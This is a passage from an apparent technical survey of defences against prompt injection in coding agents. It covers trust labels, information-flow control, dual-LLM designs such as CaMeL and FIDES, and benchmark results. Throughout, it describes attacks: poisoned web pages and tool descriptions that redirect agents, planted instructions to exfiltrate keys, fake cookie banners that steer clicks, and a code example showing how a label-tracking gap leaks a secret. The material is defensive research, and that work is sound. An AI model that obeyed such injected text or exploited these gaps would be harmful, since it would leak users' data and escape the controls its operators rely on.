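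People disagree about whether every unpacked file should carry the mark. NVD's *CVE-2025-46652 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, concerns another archive tool that doesn't pass the mark on to the files it unpacks. The entry is listed as "disputed", partly because more marks lead to more warnings, which users may learn to ignore. Claude Code's users seem to have reacted similarly to its permission prompts.

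The scheme is still in use, and Microsoft continues to repair it. *New Windows Flaw Lets Attackers Bypass Mark of the Web* (Underhill, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the company patched a flaw in Windows Remote Assistance that could let attackers evade the mark. The patch shows that Microsoft still considers the mark worth defending, but it doesn't show how many attacks the mark stops.

### Pull requests from forks in GitHub Actions

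GitHub Actions runs a software project's tests and other automated jobs when something happens in its repository. An outsider who wants to change the project usually makes a copy, called a fork, edits it and sends the project a pull request. On public projects, when a pull request comes from a fork, a job started by the ordinary `pull_request` trigger can read the repository but not write to it, and it receives none of the project's stored secrets, such as the key for publishing a release. GitHub itself records which repository the change came from, so a contributor cannot remove the evidence of origin by copying a file.

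Some jobs need more access, for example to label the pull request. For these, GitHub has a second trigger, `pull_request_target`, which runs the project's own version of the job with access to the project's secrets and often permission to write to the repository. This is reasonably safe as long as the job runs only the project's code. But maintainers sometimes add a step that downloads and tests the contributor's code, which then runs with the project's privileges. This is the same mistake as giving the second `pytest` run generous limits because the team wrote the command.

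GitHub still distinguishes between forks and the main repository, but the distinction applies to code, not text. The job in the Cline case belonged to the project itself, so the limits on forks did not cover the issue titles that the job passed to Claude Code.

### Coarse and fine-grained schemes

The two surviving schemes are coarse. Office controls whether a document's macros may run, and GitHub controls whether a job gets secrets and write access. The fine-grained schemes in Java and .NET could in principle give each component exactly the permissions it needed, but someone had to work out what those were. People often avoided that work by granting every permission or by moving the program to a place where the rules didn't apply. Users get around Office's block too, but its default makes much less work for them, because most documents from the internet work well without macros.

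Some schemes with only two levels of privilege were also dropped. Java's original sandbox recognized only two origins, and its developers replaced it because it gave trusted code too much access. Microsoft withdrew support from .NET's two-level sandbox along with the rest of CAS. In both systems, pieces of code with different privileges ran in the same process and called each other's functions, so the runtime had to check every sensitive call. Office and GitHub, by contrast, make their main decision before the code starts. Because the systems differ in both the number of permissions and where they are enforced, four cases are too few to show which mattered more.

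The developers of both abandoned systems recommend restricting the whole application instead. Mullan and Buckley suggest using containers, virtual machines or operating-system limits, as does Microsoft. For an agent, this advice favours giving each tier its own sandbox over applying different permissions to the team's code and the model's code inside one `pytest` process. The harness would then have to choose a sandbox before the run, based on the least trusted file that `pytest` will load.

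## How do trust labels travel through an agent's context?

To choose a sandbox before `pytest` starts, a harness has to determine how trustworthy the command and every file behind it are. With information-flow control (IFC), the harness does this by labeling each piece of data, labeling anything derived from that data according to its sources, and checking the labels before it acts. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes experimental versions of this in GitHub Copilot's command-line agent and in Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents.

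### Labels and how they combine

The simplest integrity scheme has two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). The order T ⊑ U means that data may flow from a trusted place to an untrusted one, but not back. The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the least restrictive label that covers both:

- T ⊔ T = T
- T ⊔ U = U
- U ⊔ U = U

A single untrusted input therefore makes the whole result untrusted. This is Biba's low-water-mark rule with the scale reversed, so an agent's context rises to the most restrictive label it has received. Labels that can be ordered and joined in this way form a lattice. Because a language model mixes all its inputs, Costa and colleagues label each model response with the join of the labels on every message and tool description in the prompt.

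A confidentiality label can list the people allowed to read something. Anyone who reads a result may learn about all its sources, so the join keeps only the people on every source's list. In Microsoft's example, an agent is answering Alex's email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the sales figures, and Marco, who isn't supposed to see them yet, has written to ask about them. A reply based on both emails has the readers {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco without asking. This prevents a leak even though nobody is attacking the agent. If Priya had copied Marco in, the result would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go out.

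A full label is a pair, such as (U, {Alex}) for untrusted data that only Alex may read.

### The check before a tool call

A tool call has one label for the decision to make it, which comes from the model's context, and another for each argument. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write the context's label as ℓ and the arguments' labels as ℓ₁ to ℓₙ. A policy sets an upper limit for each, π for the call and π₁ to πₙ for the arguments. The call may go ahead only if

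ℓ ⊑ π, and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument i.

Two policies cover most practical cases. The trusted-action policy allows a tool call only if the context is trusted, and it can also require particular arguments to be trusted. The permitted-flow policy lets a tool send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. For tools that send data, Kolluri and colleagues accept a call that satisfies either policy. A confidential message can therefore go to an outsider if the context is trusted, because they assume the user must have wanted that.

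The harness needs to label both the decision to make a call and the call's arguments, because an attack can come through either. If a poisoned web page persuades the agent to run the team's own deployment script, the script is trusted but the decision to run it isn't. If the agent decides to run an installer before it has seen the page, then passes the page's text to the installer unread, the decision is trusted but the text isn't. An untrusted argument is often acceptable in the body of a chat message but much more dangerous in a shell command, where it determines what the computer does. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) requires authorization for the exact effect of shell text, patches and generated code, unless a validator limits what they can do. The decision to make the call needs separate authorization.

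### The date-library task with labels

Suppose the date library is in a private repository. The GitHub tool server, which Microsoft helped extend, labels content from private repositories as trusted. Suppose also that running code requires both a trusted context and trusted code.

| Step | Context before | Code that will run | Decision | Context after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Run `pytest` | T | T | Allow | T |
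| 2. Run the helper script | T | T | Allow | T |
| 3. Read the web page | T | None | Allow, since reading runs no code | T ⊔ U = U |
| 4. Run the setup script | U | U | Block, or ask the user | U |
| 5. Run `pytest` again | U | U | Block, or ask the user | U |

After step 3, everything the model writes is untrusted, including its correction to the test file. Either the context or the file is then enough to make step 5 fail the check. If the developer opened a new conversation before step 5, the context would be trusted again, and the file's label would be the only sign of the problem. Labels therefore have to stay with files as well as with the conversation.

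The labels record what the model has read, so a harmless web page leads to the same decisions as a poisoned one. The result also depends heavily on the starting labels. If all repository contents are untrusted, as Bouras and colleagues assume, the context becomes untrusted as soon as the model reads its first project file, and even step 1 can fail.

### From a label to an isolation tier

Microsoft's policy engine decides whether to allow a call, deny it or ask a person. The harness could run an untrusted script under limits chosen according to the label, instead of blocking it.

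Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, built a shell for agents that works roughly this way. Every command runs in the same kind of sandbox, and some files and addresses are always off limits. Within those bounds, the labels decide the rest:

| Integrity | Data read so far | Files the command may change | Where it may send requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Public or confidential | Any the sandbox allows | Anywhere the sandbox allows |
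| Untrusted | Public | The task's folder and temporary files | Anywhere the sandbox allows |
| Untrusted | Confidential | The task's folder and temporary files | Only to permitted readers of the data |

A check before the call isn't enough here, because nobody can reliably predict which files a shell command will open. Flowsh updates the label while the command runs:

command's label = context ⊔ arguments ⊔ files opened ⊔ network addresses contacted

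It holds file changes in a temporary layer until the command ends, then applies them if the final label permits. It has to check network requests before they are sent, because it can't undo them. In step 5, `pytest` could start, open the edited test file and still write its results to the task's folder. But if it had also read confidential data, it couldn't send anything to an address that doesn't belong to a permitted reader.

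A harness can tighten network and file limits partway through a run, and Wang and Zheng's sandbox can already change such limits between the stages of a task. But a harness can't easily move a running program from the host's kernel into a microVM. It would have to choose between the two at the start, using what it knows then, such as the context's label and the labels of files the command is likely to load. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader design in which labels on an agent's inputs persist in its memory and eventually restrict the system calls its tools can make.

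Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and on 17 office tasks, such as managing email and sorting software issues. They also planted 19 attacks in the office tasks and made the worst-case assumption that the attacker controlled everything the model wrote after reading the planted text. The results below are for agents running without a person to approve exceptions. The "Labels on the agent only" setup treats the output of every shell command as untrusted and confidential.

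| Defence | Terminal-Bench runs completed | Office runs completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 77.9% | 94.1% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 64.8% | 76.5% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 2.2% | 47.1% | 0 of 39 |
| Labels on the agent only | 21.3% | 35.3% | 0 of 32 |
| Flowsh | 61.8% | 58.8% | 0 of 40 |

Flowsh does far better than the strict sandbox, but that sandbox makes the whole filesystem read-only, which rules out most command-line work. Flowsh's results are closer to those of the standard sandbox, which is modelled on Claude Code's settings and applies the same limits to all code. The standard sandbox completed more work than Flowsh in both sets of tasks. It failed against attackers three times, each time to the same attack, which wrote to a code editor's task file. A longer list of protected files would probably have stopped it.

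Labels look better when someone is available to approve exceptions. In that setting, Flowsh completed 67.8% of the Terminal-Bench runs with 0.4 approval requests per completed task, while the standard sandbox completed 64.4% with 10.0. The sandbox's request count is high partly because the researchers counted a request for every action that the sandbox couldn't guarantee to be safe. Many developers who use such a sandbox would let those actions run.

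The office tasks also suggest that a team may not need many tiers. Without approvals, Flowsh completed all 24 runs that didn't combine untrusted with confidential data, but only 6 of the 27 that did. With monitoring, a shell call took 412–982 milliseconds, compared with 61–78 in the lax sandbox, and whole tasks took 17–34% longer.

### How FIDES keeps the context trusted

Once an agent's context is labeled untrusted, the label affects every later action, so Costa and colleagues designed FIDES to delay that point. Its planner is the part of the harness that decides, after each message, whether to query the model, call a tool or finish. A basic planner adds every tool result to the conversation, but the FIDES planner first compares the result's label with the context's. If adding the result would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the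 model only the variable's name. It can do this field by field, so the model might see an email's trusted date but not its untrusted body.

With FIDES, the date-library task could go differently from step 3 onwards:

1. The agent fetches the web page. FIDES stores the text in a variable labelled U, and the context stays T.
2. The model asks a separate model, which has no tools, whether the page recommends upgrading the time-zone package. The answer goes into a second variable, also labelled U.
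3. The planner's model inspects the second variable and sees only "yes" or "no".
4. If the answer is yes, the model writes its own command to upgrade the package.
5. The policy engine checks the labels on the context and the command before the command runs.

When an agent inspects a variable, its context normally takes on that variable's label. But FIDES can restrict the separate model to a fixed type of answer and include that type in the label. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, a choice from a list a little more, and free text has no fixed limit. A policy can accept the one-bit answer in step 3 as harmless enough for a trusted action. An attacker who controls the page could then trigger or prevent the upgrade, but couldn't write the command.

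This works only because the model already knows how to upgrade a package. If the task requires the page's own installation commands, the script will contain untrusted text whichever model copies it out. The harness would then have to block the script, ask the user or run it in a strict tier. *SPA* (2026) describes a related system that also treats summaries of untrusted text, such as emails, as untrusted.

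### What FIDES guarantees

Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of label tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. The property requires that the steps the agent took, taken together, would produce the same public contents from any two sets of starting data that differ only in their secrets. An agent that copied a password into a public file would violate it, because a different password would produce a different file.

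The definition compares the results of one fixed sequence of steps, so it doesn't cover what an observer could learn from the agent's choice of steps. Suppose an agent reads a confidential customer list, then downloads one package if the customers are European and another if they aren't. The list never leaves the machine, but whoever runs the package service can guess whether the customers are European. A stronger property, non-interference, would rule this out. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret. Their proof also treats the model as deterministic and leaves out side channels such as timing.

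*SPA* closes part of this gap by having the agent produce a plan before it acts. If a branch or loop in the plan depends on untrusted or confidential data, every step inside it inherits that label, even if the step doesn't use the data directly. In the example, both downloads would count as confidential.

FIDES can also enforce safety properties, such as "Never contact a new address after reading a credentials file." These are rules a monitor can apply by watching the sequence of actions and stopping the agent before it breaks one. But FIDES doesn't stop attacks that change only what the agent tells the user. In one of the benchmark's attacks, planted text makes a travel assistant praise a particular destination. Similarly, a coding agent could pass on a false explanation of why a script is safe, and the developer might then approve the script.

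### The 2025 results

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office applications. None of the benchmark's tools runs code. They used GPT-4o and o1, which much stronger models have long since replaced.

In tests with GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. Hiding text reduced the number of successful attacks, but only the checks stopped them all. With the checks on, the benefit of hiding text is that the agent can complete more tasks. The figures below are simple averages of the four applications' completion rates, with no attacks present.

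| Model | Policy checks | Basic planner | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Off | 84.3% | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o | On | 41.9% | 50.0% |
| o1 | Off | 84.0% | 77.6% |
| o1 | On | 44.4% | 60.8% |

With its checks off, FIDES offers no guarantee, and it scored 6.3 points below the basic planner with o1 and 23.7 points below it with GPT-4o. Costa and colleagues highlight the smaller loss. A team moving from an unprotected agent to FIDES with its checks on would have lost about 23 points with o1 and 34 with GPT-4o. Some of that loss was deliberate, because many banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also what an attacker would want. The setup script likewise has the agent follow instructions from the web page.

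The test's perfect security record is less informative about coding agents for two reasons. The researchers labelled a data field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark targeted it, so no attack could arrive through a field wrongly labelled trusted. Their trusted-action policy also checked only the context, not the arguments. Applied to a shell tool, that policy would let the agent run an untrusted script as long as the model hadn't read it.

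Kolluri and colleagues object to comparing a protected agent with an unprotected one that can act freely, because real agents usually ask a person before doing anything consequential. They instead measured the share of tasks an agent could finish without asking. With GPT-5, this was 35.1% for a basic agent that needed approval for every consequential action, 43.4% for the same agent with labels, 57.1% for FIDES and 72.7% for their own agent, Prudentia. Prudentia uses the same enforcement as FIDES, but it gives the model information about the labels and policies, makes it plan before opening a variable and lets it ask the user to endorse untrusted data. With GPT-4o, however, Prudentia cost roughly four to ten times as much per task as the basic agent with labels.

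### When the assumptions fail

These guarantees assume that the user, the planner's model and the tools are trustworthy, and that every source has the right label.

The user's messages start out trusted, so if an attacker gets the user to paste in a prompt, as in Anthropic's internal exercise, that prompt bypasses the integrity checks. A permitted-flow check could still stop credentials from leaving, but only if the policy makes no exception for trusted contexts.

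An unreliable model can't change the labels, because the harness keeps them. But any destructive code it writes from trusted inputs alone will pass every integrity check. The exception for trusted contexts also becomes dangerous, because the model may be sending confidential data by mistake rather than at the user's request. Kim and colleagues note that removing the exception would catch such leaks but would probably lead to more approval requests.

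A malicious tool server can put instructions in a tool's description. FIDES treats tool descriptions as trusted, so the instructions reach the model without changing the context's label. A tool can also return the wrong label for its results. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* leaves most tools outside the part of the system that has to be trustworthy, but puts the labels and the code that propagates them inside it. If a tool assigns labels, at least the part that does so therefore needs the same protection as the policy engine.

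Mislabelled sources are probably the most common problem, because somebody has to choose the labels and the choices are often crude. For example, a private repository might be labelled trusted even though an employee has pasted a customer's bug report into it. Flowsh gives each network address a single label, so everything on GitHub gets the same one. In its tests, package repositories were labelled trusted, even though they may host packages from many authors.

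Missing labels are a problem too. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which introduces Agent Framework's version of FIDES, warns that it treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If a developer forgets to label the tool that fetches web pages, the setup script in step 4 will pass as trusted. The opposite default is safer but can stop most of the work, as it did for the agent that treated all shell output as untrusted and confidential. As a compromise, *APPA* (2026) proposes keeping the known part of the label, along with a list of the sources that still lack one. A call can go ahead on incomplete labels only if it would also pass with the labels filled in.

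## Can untrusted text be kept away from the model that writes the code?

FIDES hides untrusted tool results from its main model, but that model still decides what to do next after every step. Some designs go further and have the model write the whole plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, so an injected instruction can't change the plan. This is difficult for a coding agent because it learns much of what it needs to know, such as why a test failed, only after the plan is written.

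### The dual-LLM pattern

Simon Willison proposed the basic idea, the dual-LLM pattern, in 2023. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes its parts. A privileged model plans and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, carries out the tool calls and passes values between the models. It shows the privileged model only the names of the variables that hold untrusted text.

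Suppose the developer of the date library already knows that the time-zone package is outdated and asks the agent to upgrade it. The privileged model might write this plan:

```python
page = read_page("time-zone package: release notes")
version = quarantined_model("Which version fixes the date bug?", page)
install("time-zone package", version)
run("pytest")
```

The agent then works as follows:

1. The orchestrator fetches the web page and stores its text in `page`.
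2. It gives that text to the quarantined model and stores the answer in `version`.
3. It replaces the name `version` with the stored answer and installs that version.
4. It runs the tests and shows the developer the result.

If an attacker has hidden an instruction on the page to send out the developer's login keys, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it can only write to `version`. The plan contains no step that sends anything, and the page can't add one. Security researchers call this control-flow integrity, which means the attacker can't change which actions the plan contains or the logic that connects them.

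### What CaMeL adds

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a well-known system of this kind. Its privileged model writes the plan as a Python program, which runs in CaMeL's own interpreter. The interpreter tracks which earlier values each new value came from. It also attaches tags, called capabilities, that limit where values may go, and checks them against a policy before each tool call. In the plan above, `version` came from `page`, so its tag would show an untrusted source. A policy could then block the installation, require the developer's approval, or allow the version only if it is on an approved list.

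These checks stop agents from completing many tasks. Two groups have rerun CaMeL on parts of AgentDojo, the benchmark that Costa and colleagues used for FIDES. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran the benchmark's 16 banking tasks three times each. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) ran its 21 Slack tasks once. The figures below are for runs without attacks.

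| Tasks | Model | Completed, checks off | Completed, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Banking | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Slack | Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 of 21 | 5 of 21 |
| Slack | Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| Slack | GPT-5.4 | 17 of 21 | 5 of 21 |
| Slack | Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 of 21 | 4 of 21 |

The fixed plan stops many attacks on its own, but a team that leaves the checks off is still exposed to the others. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 combinations of banking task and attack. In 97, the attack needed an action that a sensible plan for the task would never contain. In the other 47, the plan already included an action that the attacker could misuse, so only the checks could help.

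### False values and chosen branches

An attacker who controls the release notes still controls the value of `version`. If an old release of the package has a known security flaw, the attacker could recommend that release in the notes, and the unaltered plan would install it.

The plan can also be so broad that fixing it in advance achieves little. In one banking task, the agent has to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the checks off, CaMeL's privileged model sometimes wrote a loop that turned each instruction in the file into a tool call. Whoever wrote the file could then choose the actions without altering the plan, and two attacks succeeded this way. A plan to "follow the installation steps on this page" would have the same weakness.

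Untrusted data can also cause a subtler problem by determining which branch of a plan runs. Dongol (2026) analyses this problem in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* and checks the results with the proof assistant Isabelle. Some tasks, such as answering meeting requests using the user's calendar, require an agent to disclose private information, so Dongol doesn't count every disclosure as a leak. Dongol compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and checks but never follows injected instructions. The agent fails if an attacker can use it to tell apart two possible secrets that would be indistinguishable through the reference agent, whatever input it received.

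Dongol applied this test to small dual-LLM agents whose quarantined model can see the user's private notes:

| Design | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No tags | Leaks | The quarantined model can copy the notes into an answer that the plan sends |
| Tags on values | Secure, whatever the quarantined model does | The check refuses any message that carries a private value |
| Tags on values, with a branch that depends on the answer | Leaks | The plan sends either 1 or 0, and the choice depends on the notes |

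The secure design protects the notes by blocking even the honest reply, so it fails at the task. It stops being secure if the attacker can see the contents of blocked requests, for example in an error message. In the design with a branch, each message passes the tag check, but the choice of message leaks information, as the choice of package does in the customer-list example.

The proofs cover only leaks, so a system would still count as secure if an injection deleted the project without revealing anything. The proofs also require the agent to have a plan before it reads untrusted text, so they don't apply to agents such as Codex, which choose each action after seeing the result of the last one.

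Dongol modelled CaMeL's normal mode. CaMeL's strict mode is meant to close this gap by tagging values with the conditions that control them. Zhou and colleagues tried both modes on the Slack tasks and found that the agent completed almost the same number in each, so strict mode may barely reduce what the agent can do. But Garby and colleagues show that even an interpreter that tracks conditions can miss a leak.

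### Gaps in CaMeL's tracking

Consider a program like this one, where `balance` is secret:

```python
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > threshold:
    tmp = False
if tmp:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email(outsider, "rich")
```

If the balance is above the threshold, the interpreter sets `tmp` to false and tags it as secret. It then skips the line that would have changed `rich`. Because the interpreter tags a variable only when it assigns a value to it, `rich` stays true and untagged. The last condition therefore looks public, and the email goes out. If the balance is lower, `rich` becomes false and no email is sent, so the outsider learns whether the balance is above the threshold.

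A privileged model that has read nothing hostile is unlikely to write such an odd program, but outside data can still affect later plans in CaMeL. When a plan fails, ordinary Python code outside the interpreter prompts the privileged model to try again, and each new attempt starts without tags even though it depends on what went wrong before. CaMeL censors the error messages, which reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. Whether a check blocked the last attempt can also depend on one bit of a secret, and a program that can repeat the loop could extract the whole secret one bit at a time.

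Garby and colleagues also found that inserting an untrusted value into a string made the value trusted. This seems the most likely of the three gaps to matter in everyday coding, because agents constantly build shell commands by inserting values into strings. It also looks the easiest to fix.

### The LLMbda calculus

To avoid such gaps, Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for writing agents. Every value and every conversation with a model has a label. The retry loop is written in the same language, so labels survive from one attempt to the next. LLMbda also stops a program from adding to a public conversation inside a branch that depends on a secret. Otherwise, whether the addition appeared would reveal which branch the program took.

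LLMbda makes the dual-LLM pattern optional. The command `fork` runs part of a program with a temporary copy of the conversation, and `clear` empties the conversation. When a task needs the pattern, a programmer can use both commands to have a model read a web page in isolation.

The researchers proved a form of non-interference, the property that Costa and colleagues considered too restrictive for FIDES, and checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. Take two starting states that differ only in data an observer isn't allowed to see. Let μ₀(x) and μ₁(x) be the probabilities that the agent finishes with visible result x from each state. Both sets of probabilities can add up to less than 1, because the agent may get stuck or never finish. The theorem states that there is a single set of probabilities ω(x), adding up to at most 1, such that for every x:

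μ₀(x) ≤ ω(x) and μ₁(x) ≤ ω(x)

If the agent always finishes, μ₀ and μ₁ are identical, and the observer learns nothing. Otherwise, the statistical distance between them is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. For example, if the agent fails to finish 10% of the time from one state and never from the other, the distance is at most 5 percentage points. The theorem covers every LLMbda program without exceptions for endorsed data, including programs that the model writes during the task.

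Strict labels made retries difficult, because one failed attempt on real data would taint all later ones. Randori, an agent written in LLMbda, therefore first runs and corrects its program in an artificial environment where all the tools return trusted data, and only then runs it on the real task. This suits banking tasks, where a made-up account behaves much like a real one. It would be harder to use for debugging, because the agent needs to see the real test failure.

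With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of the 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL did with its checks on. Across three models, Randori resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. The comparison favours Randori somewhat because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies. Its programs can also endorse untrusted data, although the privileged model must decide what to endorse before seeing any of that data. With Qwen3.7-plus, removing that option cut completed runs from 36 to 30.

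In both successful attacks, the user had endorsed a file by asking the agent to make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels could not have distinguished the real bill from the fake one, because both came from the same untrusted source.

### Why software work is harder

In the original date-library task, the developer doesn't know why a test is failing and asks the agent to fix it. If all repository contents and command output are untrusted, as Bouras and colleagues assume, the privileged model isn't allowed to read the test, the library or the error message. It can plan to run `pytest`, but it doesn't have the information it needs to write a fix.

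The quarantined model could write the correction instead. The orchestrator would store the new code in a variable and save it to a file without showing it to the privileged model. This would keep the plan safe, but the code would still be untrusted, so the next `pytest` run would need strict limits.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a narrower channel for software agents. The quarantined model converts outside documentation into a rigid description of the functions a package offers, with limits such as 30 characters for a function's name. An injection is unlikely to survive that conversion, but the privileged model loses the explanations and examples, which are often the reason for reading documentation. In the date-library task, it would lose the installation steps too.

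### Plans with many branches

A planner can partly make up for what it can't see by preparing for many possibilities. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tried this with computer-use agents, which operate ordinary programs by looking at the screen and clicking. These agents normally examine the screen before every action. In the adapted version of CaMeL, the privileged model writes one long program before any model looks at the screen. When the program runs, a quarantined model describes the screen or finds a button, and a function called `verify_hypothesis` checks conditions such as whether a cookie banner is visible. The program then follows the matching branch, which the privileged model has already written.

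These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan never ran. The agent still used only 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as an unprotected one, because the privileged model wrote the program just once. A version based on FIDES, which consulted the planner at every step, used 29.6 times as many.

The researchers report that the design retained up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on the OSWorld benchmark, but the isolated agent had five attempts at each task. Of the 109 automatically graded tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without isolation, the isolated agent solved 31 (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) within five. They also report a 19% improvement for UI-TARS, a small open model, when the isolated agent had three attempts. On the first attempt, the isolated agent solved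 51 of the 339 automatically graded tasks, compared with 60 for UI-TARS alone. Repeated attempts are useful only if something can recognise the successful one, and on a real computer a failed attempt may already have changed files.

The design stops text on the screen from adding new actions, but it doesn't stop what the researchers call branch steering. They put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The plan routinely dismissed cookie banners, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code caught some versions of the attack and missed others. A second model used as a checker could not reliably tell fake banners from real ones without also rejecting legitimate actions. The researchers had left out CaMeL's data policies because a click at a given position has no fixed meaning that a policy could check.

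Advance planning works here because cookie banners, missed clicks and closed windows recur. Test failures are more varied. A planner could prepare for a missing package, but it would struggle to prepare a fix for every possible mistake in code it hasn't read.

### Short hints instead of a fixed plan

Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) drop the fixed plan in *Twin Agent* and limit how much untrusted text can influence each step. An Explore Agent reads the untrusted text, and a Safe Agent runs the commands. When the pair repairs a bug, each step works like this:

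1. The Explore Agent reads the bug report and the record of the Safe Agent's work so far.
2. It can write a hint of up to 100 characters about what to do next.
3. A detector, also a language model, checks the hint, and the harness blocks it if it looks like an injection.
4. The Safe Agent reads the hint, with a reminder that it is untrusted, and chooses a command.
5. Both agents see the command's output.

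The hint can be short because the Explore Agent also has the information the Safe Agent has. The design relies on the observation that successful attacks on recent models tend to need long texts.

Hu and colleagues tested it with GPT-5.2 on 232 real bugs from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. They inserted into each bug report an order to either write a secret code to a file or delete a file.

| Agent | Bugs fixed | Attacks that succeeded |
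|---|---|---|
| No defence | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Two agents with no communication | 0% | 0% |
| Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |
| Twin Agent, against an attack designed for it | 62.5% | 4.7% |

The second row is an extreme case of isolation because the repair agent never learned what the bug was, so it doesn't show that every dual-LLM design would fail at software work.

For the attack in the last row, the researchers searched for short hints that might persuade the Safe Agent, then added text to the bug report to make the Explore Agent copy them. The Explore Agent copied the hints every time in tests of that step. During the full repairs, malicious hints got past the detector in 57 of the 232 tasks, and the Safe Agent carried out the attack in 11. When the researchers reran those 11 tasks five times each, no attack succeeded, so the original successes were probably partly luck. Even a low success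 rate is still a risk for a public project, where anyone can file reports. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance (11 of 232), at least one of 15 attempts would succeed slightly more than half the time.

Two features of the test make Twin Agent look safer than it would be in many projects. First, both attacks asked for something unrelated to the bug, whereas a recommendation to install a malicious package could look like ordinary advice and fits easily into 100 characters. Second, only the bug report counted as untrusted. The Safe Agent read the repository and all command output directly, so the tampered test file in Bouras and colleagues' example would reach it without passing through the hint or the detector.

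Twin Agent cost about twice as much per bug as the unprotected agent and has no formal guarantee. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it completed 62.9% of AgentDojo's office tasks, compared with 30.9% for CaMeL, but the researchers had cut CaMeL's permitted retries from ten to three to save computing costs. A harness that assigns isolation tiers would still receive code from a model exposed to untrusted text, though much less of it.

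### Language-based agent control

Zhou and colleagues let the agent react to what it reads and use a programming language to limit what it can do. In their approach, language-based agent control, the model must answer with a program of a specified type. A type describes the kind of result a program produces and, in a language such as Haskell, the effects it may have, such as writing files. Before a program runs, a type checker rejects it if it doesn't have the specified type.

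In one example, an agent compiles a bibliography that may contain only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that writes to the file accepts only entries of a type called `Trusted`, and only the function that fetches entries from DBLP can create them. The agent can sort and filter entries, but a program that tries to write an invented one won't pass the type checker. In 100 test tasks, none of the agent's 925 citations contained false details, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search.

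The same method can restrict file access. A program receives a capability for one folder and can narrow it to a file inside, but it can't turn ordinary text such as `/etc/passwd` into permission to read that file. If the program calls another agent, that agent has the same limits or tighter ones.

The dual-LLM pattern then becomes one way of using labels. The researchers' system, ELBA, uses an existing Haskell library that raises a program's label when the program reads untrusted data. The library can also run part of a program separately and return a sealed result, leaving the main program's label unchanged. If that part calls a second agent, the second agent acts as the quarantined model, but it can keep its tools because the label checks block only the calls that have become unsafe. The main agent can open the sealed result if it accepts the more restrictive label.

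ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 Slack tasks with its checks on, depending on the model, compared with 4 to 6 for CaMeL. It took about three times as long as CaMeL, mainly because it consulted the model again as new data arrived. The checks still reduced the number of tasks ELBA completed, which was 14 to 18 without them.

The benchmark's own attacks were a weak test of security, because all four models resisted every one even with the checks off. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated the worst case by replacing a second agent's instructions with the attacker's text. Between 15.5% and 42.2% of these attacks succeeded with the checks off, depending on the model, and none succeeded with the checks on.

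The researchers prove that any property the language guarantees for all well-typed programs also holds when agents write parts of the program. The guarantee doesn't cover code in other languages. The date library is written in Python, so when a Haskell program starts `pytest`, the type checker can't examine the resulting process. The tests therefore still need a process sandbox, as they do with Bouras and colleagues' command checks.

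## What can be done when almost everything an agent touches is labelled untrusted?

If the process sandbox has a loose tier and a strict one, the harness can use labels to choose between them. But every result takes on the most restrictive label among its inputs, so over time more and more of the work counts as untrusted. Security researchers call this label creep.

### How one web page reaches everything

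In the date-library task, everything the model writes after reading the web page is untrusted, including its correction to the test file. Suppose the developer opens a new conversation the next day about an unrelated bug. The context starts out trusted, but the agent begins by running `pytest`, which loads yesterday's test file. The output makes the new context untrusted, as it will in every later conversation that runs the tests. Nearly all work on the library now runs in the strict tier because of one web page.

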